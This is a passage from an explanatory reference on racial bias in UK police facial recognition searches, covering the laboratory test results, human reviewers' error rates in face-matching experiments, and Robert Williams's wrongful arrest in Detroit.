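The Home Office commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory's report, covers the Cognitec software. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images. Nearly all the images were custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, and the database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

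The volunteer's own photograph was in the database in 3,513 searches, and with no threshold it came first in 3,510 of them. The laboratory left the volunteer's photograph out in another 3,914 searches, so any face the software returned was wrong. The false positive rate in this test is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one face above the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person returned, if in the database | False positive rate, Black subjects | Asian subjects | White subjects |
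|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

The software is very good at finding people who are in the database. The bias in its wrong results matters most when the offender isn't in the database, for instance because the police have never arrested them.

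At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black subjects was about 138 times the rate for white subjects. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, and one more wrong result could have changed the ratio a lot. The difference between the two rates is still far too large to be due to chance. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about 4 to 1, but the absolute gap grows from about 5 percentage points to 39.

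At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women had the highest rate of wrong results, at 9.9%. The rate was 0.4% for Black men, 0.1% for white women and zero for white men. It was higher for Asian men than for Asian women (5.3% against 3.0%), though that difference could be due to chance. An average for all women or all Black people would have hidden much of the problem.

These rates describe the people in the probe images, but a wrong match puts someone in the database at risk. The two people usually belong to the same group, because when the software picks a wrong face, it tends to pick one of the same sex and ethnicity. A search for an unknown Black woman therefore mainly endangers other Black women whom the police have photographed.

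The laboratory also estimated who would wrongly come first on the list if the people in the probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people police arrest. At 0.70, Black and Asian people made up 56% of the wrong top candidates but about 18% of the arrests in the calculation. Black women made up 9% of the wrong top candidates and 1% of the arrests. The real database probably contains a larger share of white faces than the test database did, which would reduce these figures.

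Police choices about whom to search for also affect fairness. When the laboratory gave each group an equal share of the probe images, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates instead of 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

### The dispute over the threshold

How serious the bias is in practice depends on the threshold the police use. The Home Office says only that, at this threshold, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

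The Home Office says that the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances may be common. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted positive matches in only 81 (2%) of 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, a total that includes searches of a database of child abuse images. Some of the other searches probably failed because the picture was poor, but in many the person may not have been in the database.

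The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, had raised the threshold in 2024, after learning of the test results but before the public knew about the bias. The higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

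The fall in possible matches doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would lose only 8% of correct matches. Many of the leads that disappeared in 2024 may therefore have been wrong faces, which the higher threshold was meant to remove. But the laboratory used sharp, well-framed pictures, and a correct match to a blurred CCTV still will often score lower. Forces could have estimated how many correct matches they lost by repeating searches from solved cases and counting how often the convicted offender dropped off the list.

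A high threshold also creates a disparity. At 0.90, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. A missed match doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion, but it can leave a crime unsolved, so victims also have an interest in the threshold. The council had to weigh missed matches against false ones. It went back to the lower threshold, which kept more wrong faces on the lists, and relied on reviewers to reject them.

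### How much reviewers would have to catch

The Home Office summary puts great weight on these reviewers. It describes "manual safeguards" that were in place before the tests, and reports that the police are confident their training and practices "protect the public from the identified bias". After the tests, the police reissued their guidance and training to remind users of the checks.

Nobody had tested in the laboratory whether operators corrected the software's bias. The National Physical Laboratory states that its evaluation did not cover any such correction. The Bridges judgment had held that checking individual matches was no substitute for finding out whether the software was biased. Forces now knew that it was, but they again offered individual checks as the safeguard.

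The table below applies the earlier formula for wrongful actions to the measured rates, for 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database. It assumes that reviewers have a 90% rejection rate. The last column gives the rejection rate they would need in searches for Black subjects to match the figure for white subjects after review.

| Threshold | Wrong results, Black / white subjects | Left if reviewers reject 90% in both groups | Rejection rate needed for Black subjects |
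|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 55 / 0.4 | 5.5 / 0.04 | 99.93% |
| 0.75 | 237 / 24 | 23.7 / 2.4 | 99.0% |
| 0.70 | 510 / 116 | 51 / 11.6 | 97.7% |

If reviewers reject the same share of wrong results in both groups, the ratio between the groups does not change. To remove the disparity at 0.80, reviewers who let through one in ten wrong results in searches for white subjects could let through only about one in 1,400 in searches for Black subjects. The police guidance does not set different standards for the two groups, and it is hard to see how an operator could apply them.

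The real task may be harder than the table suggests. A single search can return several wrong faces, and the reviewers must reject all of them. If they have a 90% chance of rejecting each wrong face, independently of the others, they will reject all five faces in a list of five only 59% of the time. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test and contains far more lookalikes, so at the same threshold a search will probably return wrong faces more often.

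Elected police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces in much of England and Wales, were less confident than the Home Office. In a joint statement, their national association (APCC, 2025) criticised the lack of adequate safeguards. It knew of no harm to any individual but attributed this to luck more than design.

### What the inspectors found

The Home Office had asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) to examine how police forces used the software. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that in 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to search the available databases before closing any investigation with a suitable image.

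UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Even a small failure rate in human review matters with this many searches. As an invented example, if half of these lists contained only wrong faces and reviewers correctly rejected 99% of those lists, they would still accept a wrong match about 1,100 times a year.

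Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors' main findings. Some investigators didn't know that the results were "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further enquiries before taking enforcement action. Some did too little to corroborate a match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

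An investigator who treats the operator's choice of face as proof undermines the second human check. If the operator and the investigator each independently reject 90% of wrong faces, 1% get through, compared with 10% if the investigator simply accepts the operator's choice. The operator's comparison also cannot replace corroboration, which would clear an innocent lookalike.

Operators uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which the inspectors said made reliable matches less likely. The laboratory's error rates come from good photographs, so those rates may be a poor guide to everyday searches.

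Pete Fussey, the sociologist who watched the Met's live trials, told reporters that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny but that some investigators had accepted the computer's suggestions without scrutinising them. That doesn't necessarily make their decisions solely automated in law, because an operator had already looked at the faces. Under the 2025 Act, a court would have to ask whether the operator's involvement was meaningful, even if the detective who ordered the arrest did no checking.

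Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to ethical and proportionate use, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Searches can help to identify missing or dead people as well as suspects, so stopping them would mean losing those benefits. But the inspectors' findings contradict the assurance that two trained people always check a match before it can affect an innocent person. The findings don't measure how often the checks fail. Terms such as "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" can't give a rejection rate, either overall or for each ethnic group, so the claim that reviewers protect the public from the bias remains untested.

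### What the Information Commissioner found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias about a week before the public did, so it could hardly have asked forces earlier how they were managing it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

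When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited Leicestershire Police, it looked at retrospective searches because the force wasn't using live cameras at the time. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports good practice and areas for improvement at both Leicestershire and Essex Police.

In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published the findings of its audits of police forces in England and Wales. Compliance with data protection law was mixed, and the ICO wanted clear senior oversight of the staff who use facial recognition, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* (2026). Forces complied less well in retrospective searches than in live ones, according to Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026).

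This difference may exist because live deployments are more visible. They attract campaigners, reporters and lawsuits like the Bridges case. A database search happens at a desk, and the person in the photograph usually isn't told about it. Forces have therefore had less outside pressure to get the paperwork right for retrospective searches, although these are the older and more widespread practice.

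The Information Commissioner's audits tested compliance with data protection law, but a force can keep good records even if its reviewers do their job badly. The audits led to recommendations, but not to compensation for people a force had wrongly investigated.

### When nobody wrote the search down

The inspectors found that police don't always log their searches, according to CaraComp. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch warned that people could become suspects without realising why. The missing records weaken nearly every remedy such a person might seek.

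A man arrested for a burglary in a town he has never visited can show an alibi and go home, but he may want to know why the police suspected him. He can at least ask for the match report if the force recorded the search. Otherwise, a request for his data may turn up nothing, and he may never learn that software was involved. He would then have no reason to complain to the Information Commissioner about the search or to suspect a biased algorithm.

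A man arrested after an unrecorded search of the database can still sue for false imprisonment. English courts expect the police to justify an arrest, so the missing record can hurt the force's defence as well as his claim. If he wins, he can get compensation for the hours in custody. A discrimination claim is harder because it needs figures for each ethnic group, and these can't include unrecorded searches.

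Poor records also make the lack of known victims less reassuring. The commissioners' association knew of no individual harm in December 2025, but the police would often have been unable to trace a wrongful investigation back to a search. Computer Weekly reports that records were also sparse in Scotland, and the Scottish review found that Police Scotland had no specific policy for these searches. The low share of positive matches there may partly reflect matches that officers didn't record.

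Deletion is a remedy that doesn't depend on a record of the search, because the software can't return a photograph that the police have deleted. Yet the database includes many people whom the police never charged (Wilding and Milmo, *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, 2023), and the inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Brian Plastow, the Scottish commissioner, put the number of illegally retained images in the "hundreds of thousands", while Fraser Sampson, then his counterpart for England and Wales, thought in 2023 that there were "probably several million".

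Deleting these images would protect people before any harm occurred, without requiring anyone to prove discrimination. It would most help the groups that the police arrest most often, because the police hold more photographs of them relative to their population. It would not help people whose photographs the police hold lawfully, who face the same risk of a false match.

### What the replacement software may change

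Better software could send fewer wrong faces to reviewers. The police database runs version 5.5 of the Cognitec program, although version 5.9 exists, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias. If that is right, the police have been asking reviewers to correct errors that an update might have prevented.

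The Home Office has instead bought software from Idemia for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and a database of the same size. Idemia uses a different scoring scale. The lowest correct match scored 3,981 and the highest wrong match scored 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gave perfect results for every group, so reviewers had no bias to correct.

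Outside that range, the new software also returns wrong faces. At a threshold of 2,010, it did so in 6.6% of searches for Black subjects, 6.3% for Asian subjects and 3.5% for white subjects. The ratio between these rates is much smaller than it was for the old software at a threshold of 0.80, and the differences between ethnic groups could be due to chance. Black women again had the highest rate, at 9.1%.

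The range of thresholds that gave perfect results in the test may not do so in daily use. Blurred stills will lower the scores of some correct matches, and 19 million photographs will contain closer lookalikes than the 180,000 in the test. If the scores of correct and wrong matches overlap, the police will again have to choose between missing offenders and returning more wrong faces. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to monitor accuracy and fairness in use, but leaves later changes to the settings to policing "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that want more leads could therefore press for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024.

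The Home Office planned to start operational tests in early 2026. The new service could also let officers search from their phones nationwide, according to a Home Office document quoted in Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*. The department says it has no plans for this. In such a search, one officer in the street would make the comparisons that an operator and an investigator now make at their desks, and a wrong result would affect the person in front of that officer.

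## Experiments on people checking face matches

The Home Office relied on trained people to reject the wrong faces that its software returned, but nobody had measured how often they did so. Psychologists have measured how often people reject wrong matches in experiments where the researchers know which photographs show the same person. The rate depends on who does the checking, how alike the faces are and what the checker knows beforehand.

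### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

People recognise familiar faces well but find strangers' faces much harder. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, put the average error rate at 10–30% when people decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. Some people make almost no errors, while others barely do better than chance.

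People who check faces for a living are not necessarily better at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students, and neither experience nor training explained why some officers did well.

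A police search is harder still, because every candidate on the list is a lookalike.

### Passport officers and the candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people check the lists of similar faces that such software produces. They took real Australian passport applications and used software from Cognitec, which also supplies the UK police database, to search more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half of the lists, they replaced one of the eight faces with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

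The 48 students and members of the public were right on 47.6% of the lists. The 24 passport officers, whose daily work included such lists, were right on 48.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but missed every fraudulent application. Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their time on detailed face comparisons, were right on 69.1%. Years of service made no difference in either group of staff.

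The examiners were better than the other groups mainly at not choosing the wrong person. When the applicant was missing from the list, they wrongly picked somebody about 25 percentage points less often, but when the applicant was there, they missed the right face as often as everyone else. Avoiding false matches is the skill that prevents wrongful arrests. However, the study tested only seven examiners and couldn't establish whether their advantage came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural talent.

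### Stricter software leaves harder errors

A newer experiment, reported in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), showed one pair of faces at a time to 801 people without training in face comparison. Each person saw nine false matches and three true ones, all from one of four commercial algorithms. Some false matches would appear only at a lenient threshold, at which the software wrongly matches up to one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. Others would also appear at a strict threshold, at which it wrongly matches at most one pair in 100,000.

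Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lenient setting and 21% of those from the strictest. They therefore rejected roughly 80–90% of false matches, close to the invented rates used earlier in this reference. They also rejected a third of the true matches.

These rates are for single pairs. If a list contains eight such lookalikes and a reviewer judges each independently, the chance of rejecting all eight is 49% at the lenient setting and 15% at the strictest. Real reviewers compare the candidates with one another, so their judgements aren't independent, but the calculation helps explain why people do so badly on lists.

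A stricter threshold protects innocent people, although Edakoth and colleagues warn that it increases the risk in police work because reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Going from the lenient setting to the strictest cuts the software's false matches about a hundredfold, while the share that reviewers let through rises about two and a half times. About one-fortieth as many wrong matches would therefore get past both checks.

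Reviewers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some of the four algorithms as from others, even though all four were about equally accurate on their own. A police force that compares products only by the software's error rate would miss this difference.

### What happens when reviewers know the software's answer

The 801 reviewers didn't know what the software had concluded, whereas a police operator always knows something about it, because a face appears on the list only if the software found it similar.

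Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect of such knowledge. They gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and excluded 33 people who failed a simple check with celebrity photographs. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", attributed to either a computer or a human. Each pair had the "same" label in half of these booklets and the "different" label in the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.

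| What the label said | Different people wrongly accepted as the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The "same person" label made volunteers accept more pairs as matches, whether or not the faces belonged to the same person. It hardly changed their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they required less resemblance before calling two faces the same. This is a form of automation bias, and telling reviewers to look more carefully may not fix it, because the volunteers were still paying attention to the faces.

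Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. A second police reviewer who knows that a colleague has already accepted a match is therefore not an independent check.

In other experiments, reported in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues' *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), people worked with an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. In the first of the three experiments, which had 94 participants, people's accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower on the face pairs that the algorithm got wrong. This doesn't prove that the algorithm misled them, because those pairs may have been harder.

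In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) had their simulated system fail only on easy pairs, which more than 89% of people got right. Participants still often failed to correct its errors, and they overruled many of its correct answers. The system's help made them more accurate than before, but they were never as accurate as the system alone.

The conditions of police work may strengthen this influence. Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on automation when they match faces under time pressure. Many offenders also hide their faces from cameras. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, which reviews earlier experiments, reports that an algorithm's answer sways people more when the faces are masked.

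### Confidence scores and criminal records

Many police systems show more than a candidate's face, such as a confidence score or details of the person's past. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of both on 149 American adults recruited online. In each of two simulated searches, participants compared a real surveillance image of a robber with three candidates, rated how similar each one looked, and picked the robber or "none of them". The candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found online, so picking any of them was presumably wrong. The researchers assigned the scores and personal details at random.

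| Detail attached to the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Confidence score 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Confidence score 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they picked. A criminal record did change whom they picked, and about half of the picks went to the candidate who had one. In the search with scores, 74% of participants picked someone, compared with 57% in the search with personal details.

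The experiment can't show that a criminal record biases people more than a score does, because the search with scores used only white faces and the search with personal details used only Black faces. Most participants were white, so they may have found the Black faces harder to compare and relied more on the text. Many participants also paid little attention, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item memory check.

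The result still matters for discrimination. Members of a group that police arrest more often will tend to have longer records. A reviewer who sees those records may then pick innocent people from that group more often, even without thinking about race. Stewart and Kukucka did not test this, but it follows if real reviewers react as their participants did.

Some background information is useful, such as the fact that a man was in prison on the day of a street robbery and so could not have committed it. Participants still picked him a quarter of the time, perhaps because they noticed the word "prison" and missed the date. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that reviewers judge the faces first, record their decision, and only then see other information relevant to the case. The detective's other evidence then remains independent of the face comparison because it has not influenced the reviewer's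 decision.

### An examiner and an algorithm together

The strongest evidence for human review comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. They gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The participants included:

- 57 forensic examiners, who write reports for courts
- 30 reviewers, who make quicker decisions, for example in police investigations
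- 13 super-recognisers, people with a natural gift for faces
- 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students, for comparison

Each person rated every pair of photographs on a seven-point scale, from confident that the two showed different people to confident that they showed the same person. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that combining one forensic examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave perfect accuracy.

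In this test, the examiner never saw the algorithm's answer. The researchers collected the two judgements separately and averaged them, so one could offset an error in the other. In police review, by contrast, a person usually accepts or rejects what the software has already selected.

Some of the same researchers later used the 2018 data to find out when such averaging helps (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025, *Unlocking the power of partnership*). They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

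| Who judged the 20 pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.796 |
| Two people, paired at random | 0.874 |
| Two people, in the best possible pairings | 0.961 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.958 |
| Every person averaged with the algorithm | 0.944 |
| Averaged only if the person was close enough to the algorithm's accuracy, otherwise the algorithm alone | 0.975 |

Averaging a person's answers with the algorithm's helps when the two are about equally accurate. A person somewhat less accurate than the algorithm can still improve the result by making different mistakes, but a much less accurate person adds mostly noise. In a second test, with 73 people and 84 pairs of faces, about a quarter of the combinations were less accurate than the algorithm alone.

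The last row of the table is probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured the benefit on the same answers. The algorithm also dates from 2017, and as algorithms improve, fewer people will be close enough to them in accuracy to improve the results. Averaging also helps less with a candidate list than with random pairs, because the software has already given every face on the list a high score.

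### The other-race effect

People generally find it harder to tell apart faces from an ethnic group they have less experience with, which psychologists call the other-race effect. If most reviewers are white, they might accept a larger share of the false matches that involve Black or Asian people, which would widen the disparity already produced by the software.

None of these experiments was designed to measure how the other-race effect influences the review of machine matches, but some contain related evidence. White and colleagues checked afterwards whether accuracy on candidate lists differed with the applicant's ethnicity. It was slightly higher for non-white applicants (52.3%) than for white ones (48.1%), the opposite of what the other-race effect would usually produce. They suggest this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had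 more white faces to choose from and could find closer lookalikes.

If that explanation is right, people from the largest groups in a police database would be matched with the closest lookalikes. If the police arrest a group unusually often, false matches for its members would then be both more common and harder to reject.

Howard and colleagues found that labels swayed Black and white volunteers about equally. This suggests that automation bias doesn't depend much on the reviewer's race, but it doesn't show whether reviewers make more errors on faces from groups other than their own. Kokje and colleagues showed mostly white participants equal numbers of white and Arab faces. Eleven of the algorithm's 14 errors were on Arab faces, so errors that reviewers failed to correct would have affected mainly Arab people. However, only six of the 14 were false matches, the kind of error that can lead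 to a wrongful arrest, and four of those six were on Arab faces.

How much the other-race effect matters also depends on the software. Suppose reviewers let through 30% of false matches for Black people and 20% for white people (invented figures). This would multiply any existing ratio between the two groups' false match rates by 1.5. In the laboratory test of the UK's old software at a threshold of 0.80, the ratio was already about 138 to 1, so the software would remain the main problem. For the new Idemia software at the lower threshold described earlier, the ratio would rise from about 1.9 to 2.8, and nearly half of the remaining gap would come from the reviewers.

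### Which remedies have evidence

Training is the most commonly proposed solution, but the evidence that it works is weak. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits as small and inconsistent, although Edakoth and colleagues cite a study in which novices improved after learning to focus on particular facial features. Few users get any training. A 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which Stewart and Kukucka cite, found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed a course, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

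Selecting talented people has better support. Ability varies widely and is stable from one test to the next, so a police force could test its staff and give the work to those who score highest. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that police super-recognisers did better on difficult tests, including tests with candidate lists.

Super-recognisers may be prone to wrongly judging that two faces belong to the same person, which is a dangerous error in policing. In Towler, Dunn and colleagues' *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), they were about as accurate as forensic examiners but quicker, more confident and more inclined to say "same person". Examiners worked slowly and favoured neither answer. However, Howard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which super-recognisers demanded more resemblance than other people did before accepting a match on difficult tests,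 so the tendency isn't settled. A force that selects people by test scores should measure wrong acceptances separately from overall accuracy.

Hiding the software's scores and ranking is a plausible remedy, mainly because of evidence from fingerprint work. In a 2012 experiment described by Stewart and Kukucka, researchers shuffled the list of possible matches before giving it to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. Shuffling every list would spread this bias at random, and hiding the scores would remove another cue. None of these experiments tested whether these changes reduce wrong face matches.

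Kokje and colleagues tested delaying the algorithm's answer. In their last experiment, 86 people compared faces under several conditions. In one, they saw the answer immediately. In another, they decided first and saw it only if it contradicted them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. On the pairs that the algorithm got wrong, people ended up giving its wrong answer about 38% of the time when they decided first, compared with 28% when they saw it immediately.

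This happened because many people made the same mistake as the algorithm and received no warning because they agreed with it. The algorithm was wrong on only nine pairs, so the difference may not hold in general. But it shows that hiding the algorithm's answer, though it can prevent people from copying a mistake, can't prevent them from making the same one independently.

Good evidence supports using independent second reviewers. In the table of averages, two people chosen at random did better than one, and well-matched pairs did better still. The two-person check in UK police searches doesn't get the full benefit because the investigating officer receives the photograph that the operator chose, which works like a "same person" label.

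Planting known non-matches, the test for rubber-stamping described earlier, is still only a proposal. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it. If half the faces on each list belong to such people and look as similar to the suspect as the rest, about half of the wrong picks will fall on them when the offender isn't on the list. These picks harm nobody and show how often each reviewer makes mistakes. The method would make lists longer, which might reduce accuracy.

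### How far the results apply to police work

Most of these experiments used sharp photographs taken from the front. Police often have a blurred still taken from above, which is harder for both people and software to compare. The sessions were also short, and examiners may rely on the software more when they are tired. In the early London trials of live cameras, operators and officers together caught at most 53% of false alerts, compared with 79–91.5% in the 2026 experiment, although the conditions were very different.

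Experiments could also understate how well police reviewers perform at work. An examiner may have hours to compare faces instead of 18 seconds, and a detective can check an alibi. Professional examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match. But many police who use face recognition are not examiners, so results from untrained volunteers may describe them better than results from specialists do.

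How often the right person appears also affects people's decisions. White and colleagues put the applicant in half of their lists, but in many police searches the person sought isn't in the database. In Kokje and colleagues' second experiment, people became more inclined to say "match" when most pairs were true matches. Operators of live cameras may develop the same habit if the system's matches are nearly always right. Someone who searches old photographs and seldom finds the offender might learn to expect no match, but only if they hear how their cases turned out.

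Finally, nobody goes to jail because of a wrong answer in an experiment. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers from software when they have an incentive to be accurate. This gives some support to the earlier argument that lawsuits and discipline make reviewers more careful, but to resemble police work, an experiment would also have to penalise wrong rejections.

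## Detroit: wrongful arrests and a court-enforced settlement

In Detroit, people went to jail when the police accepted a wrong match. Three such cases have become public, and all three people were Black, according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan. In each case, a face search matched an innocent person, someone picked that person from a photo lineup, and the police treated the choice as confirmation. One of them, Robert Williams, sued and won a settlement that changed what Detroit detectives must do after a match. A federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

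### From a watch theft to an arrest

Robert Williams is a different man from Trevis Williams, who was arrested in New York. Most details of Robert Williams's case come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which his lawyers wrote, so they are one side's account. But police leaders admitted several of the main errors at a public meeting in July 2020.

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The cameras filmed him from above for two minutes and never got a clear view of his face. A salesperson spoke to him face to face for about 25 seconds.

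The Detroit police did nothing for five months. In March 2019 a detective chose a still from the video and asked for a face search. The face was dark and turned away from the camera, and the cap hid part of it. The detective, the Detroit analyst who forwarded the picture, and the Michigan State Police, who ran the search, could each have decided that it was too poor. Detroit had no policy on face searches at the time, so it had no minimum standard for images.

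Three days later the state police named Williams as a lead. The software had matched the still to his expired driving licence but had not returned his current licence photograph, which the state also held. That should have made a reviewer suspicious. The report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and nobody in Detroit asked for them. The report did state in capital letters that the match was not grounds for an arrest.

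Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. By then Detroit required a second examiner to check each match, but the rule didn't cover earlier searches. Bussa tried to show a photo lineup to staff who had been in the shop, but Shinola didn't want to make its employees appear in court. He turned instead to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. Another detective told her there was already a face match. She compared the six photographs with a still she had brought, and chose Williams while both detectives stood beside her.

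Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day. He reported a "hit" from the face search and an identification by the contractor, but omitted that she had never seen the thief. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping approved the request because none of Bussa's supervisors was in the office. A prosecutor and then a magistrate approved it in August. Either could have refused, but neither received the video, and the request made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nobody had checked where Williams was during the theft; he was driving home from work, outside Detroit.

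In September 2019 the department limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions. This would have ruled out a search for a shoplifter, but the police didn't review the warrants they had already obtained. On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. The next day he held the still beside his face and told two detectives that it wasn't him. They could see that he was right but said they had no authority to release him, so he spent about eight more hours in custody, for a total of 30. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

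James Craig, then the police chief, blamed "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The complaint also alleges that the department gave new detectives no formal training between at least 2017 and 2020. If so, Bussa partly fits Elish's description of the operator who takes the blame for a badly designed system, although he himself chose what to leave out of the warrant request.

### Why the lineup was not independent evidence

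The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. That is less than the proof needed for a conviction but more than reasonable suspicion, the standard Detroit sets for running a face search. Courts look at all the circumstances, including facts that point to innocence.

Detroit accepts that a face match alone is not probable cause. A reliable eyewitness identification can be, so the arrests depended on the lineups. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), submitted in Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit, explains why a lineup that follows a face match is unreliable. The software searches millions of photographs for a face that resembles the offender's. An officer then hand-picks five "fillers", which are photographs of other people. If the software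 has found the wrong person, that person will probably still look more like the offender than any filler does, so the witness is likely to choose them. Philip Mayor, one of Robert Williams's lawyers, called this "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

A witness's choice is strong evidence only if witnesses choose guilty suspects much more often than innocent ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that before the lineup there is a 30% chance the suspect is guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time.

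| Why the suspect is in the lineup | Chance that the witness picks an innocent suspect | Chance that a suspect the witness picks is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| A tip, with no special resemblance to the offender | 5% | 84% |
| A face search that selected a lookalike | 40% | 39% |

When a witness picks out a suspect whom police found through a face search, the chance of guilt rises only from 30% to 39%, because the witness would often have picked an innocent lookalike too. The same choice turns a weak suspicion into a strong one when the suspect came from a tip.

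The lineup in Williams's case added even less evidence. An eyewitness might remember something the still doesn't show, such as the eyes under the brim of the cap. The contractor who viewed the lineup had seen only the footage, so she was repeating the software's comparison.

Detroit decided to require other evidence before a lineup. Another solution would be to use fillers who look as much like the offender as the suspect does. However, witnesses would then find it harder to recognise the real offender, and officers should avoid near-doubles of the suspect under Detroit's lineup rules.

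### Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff

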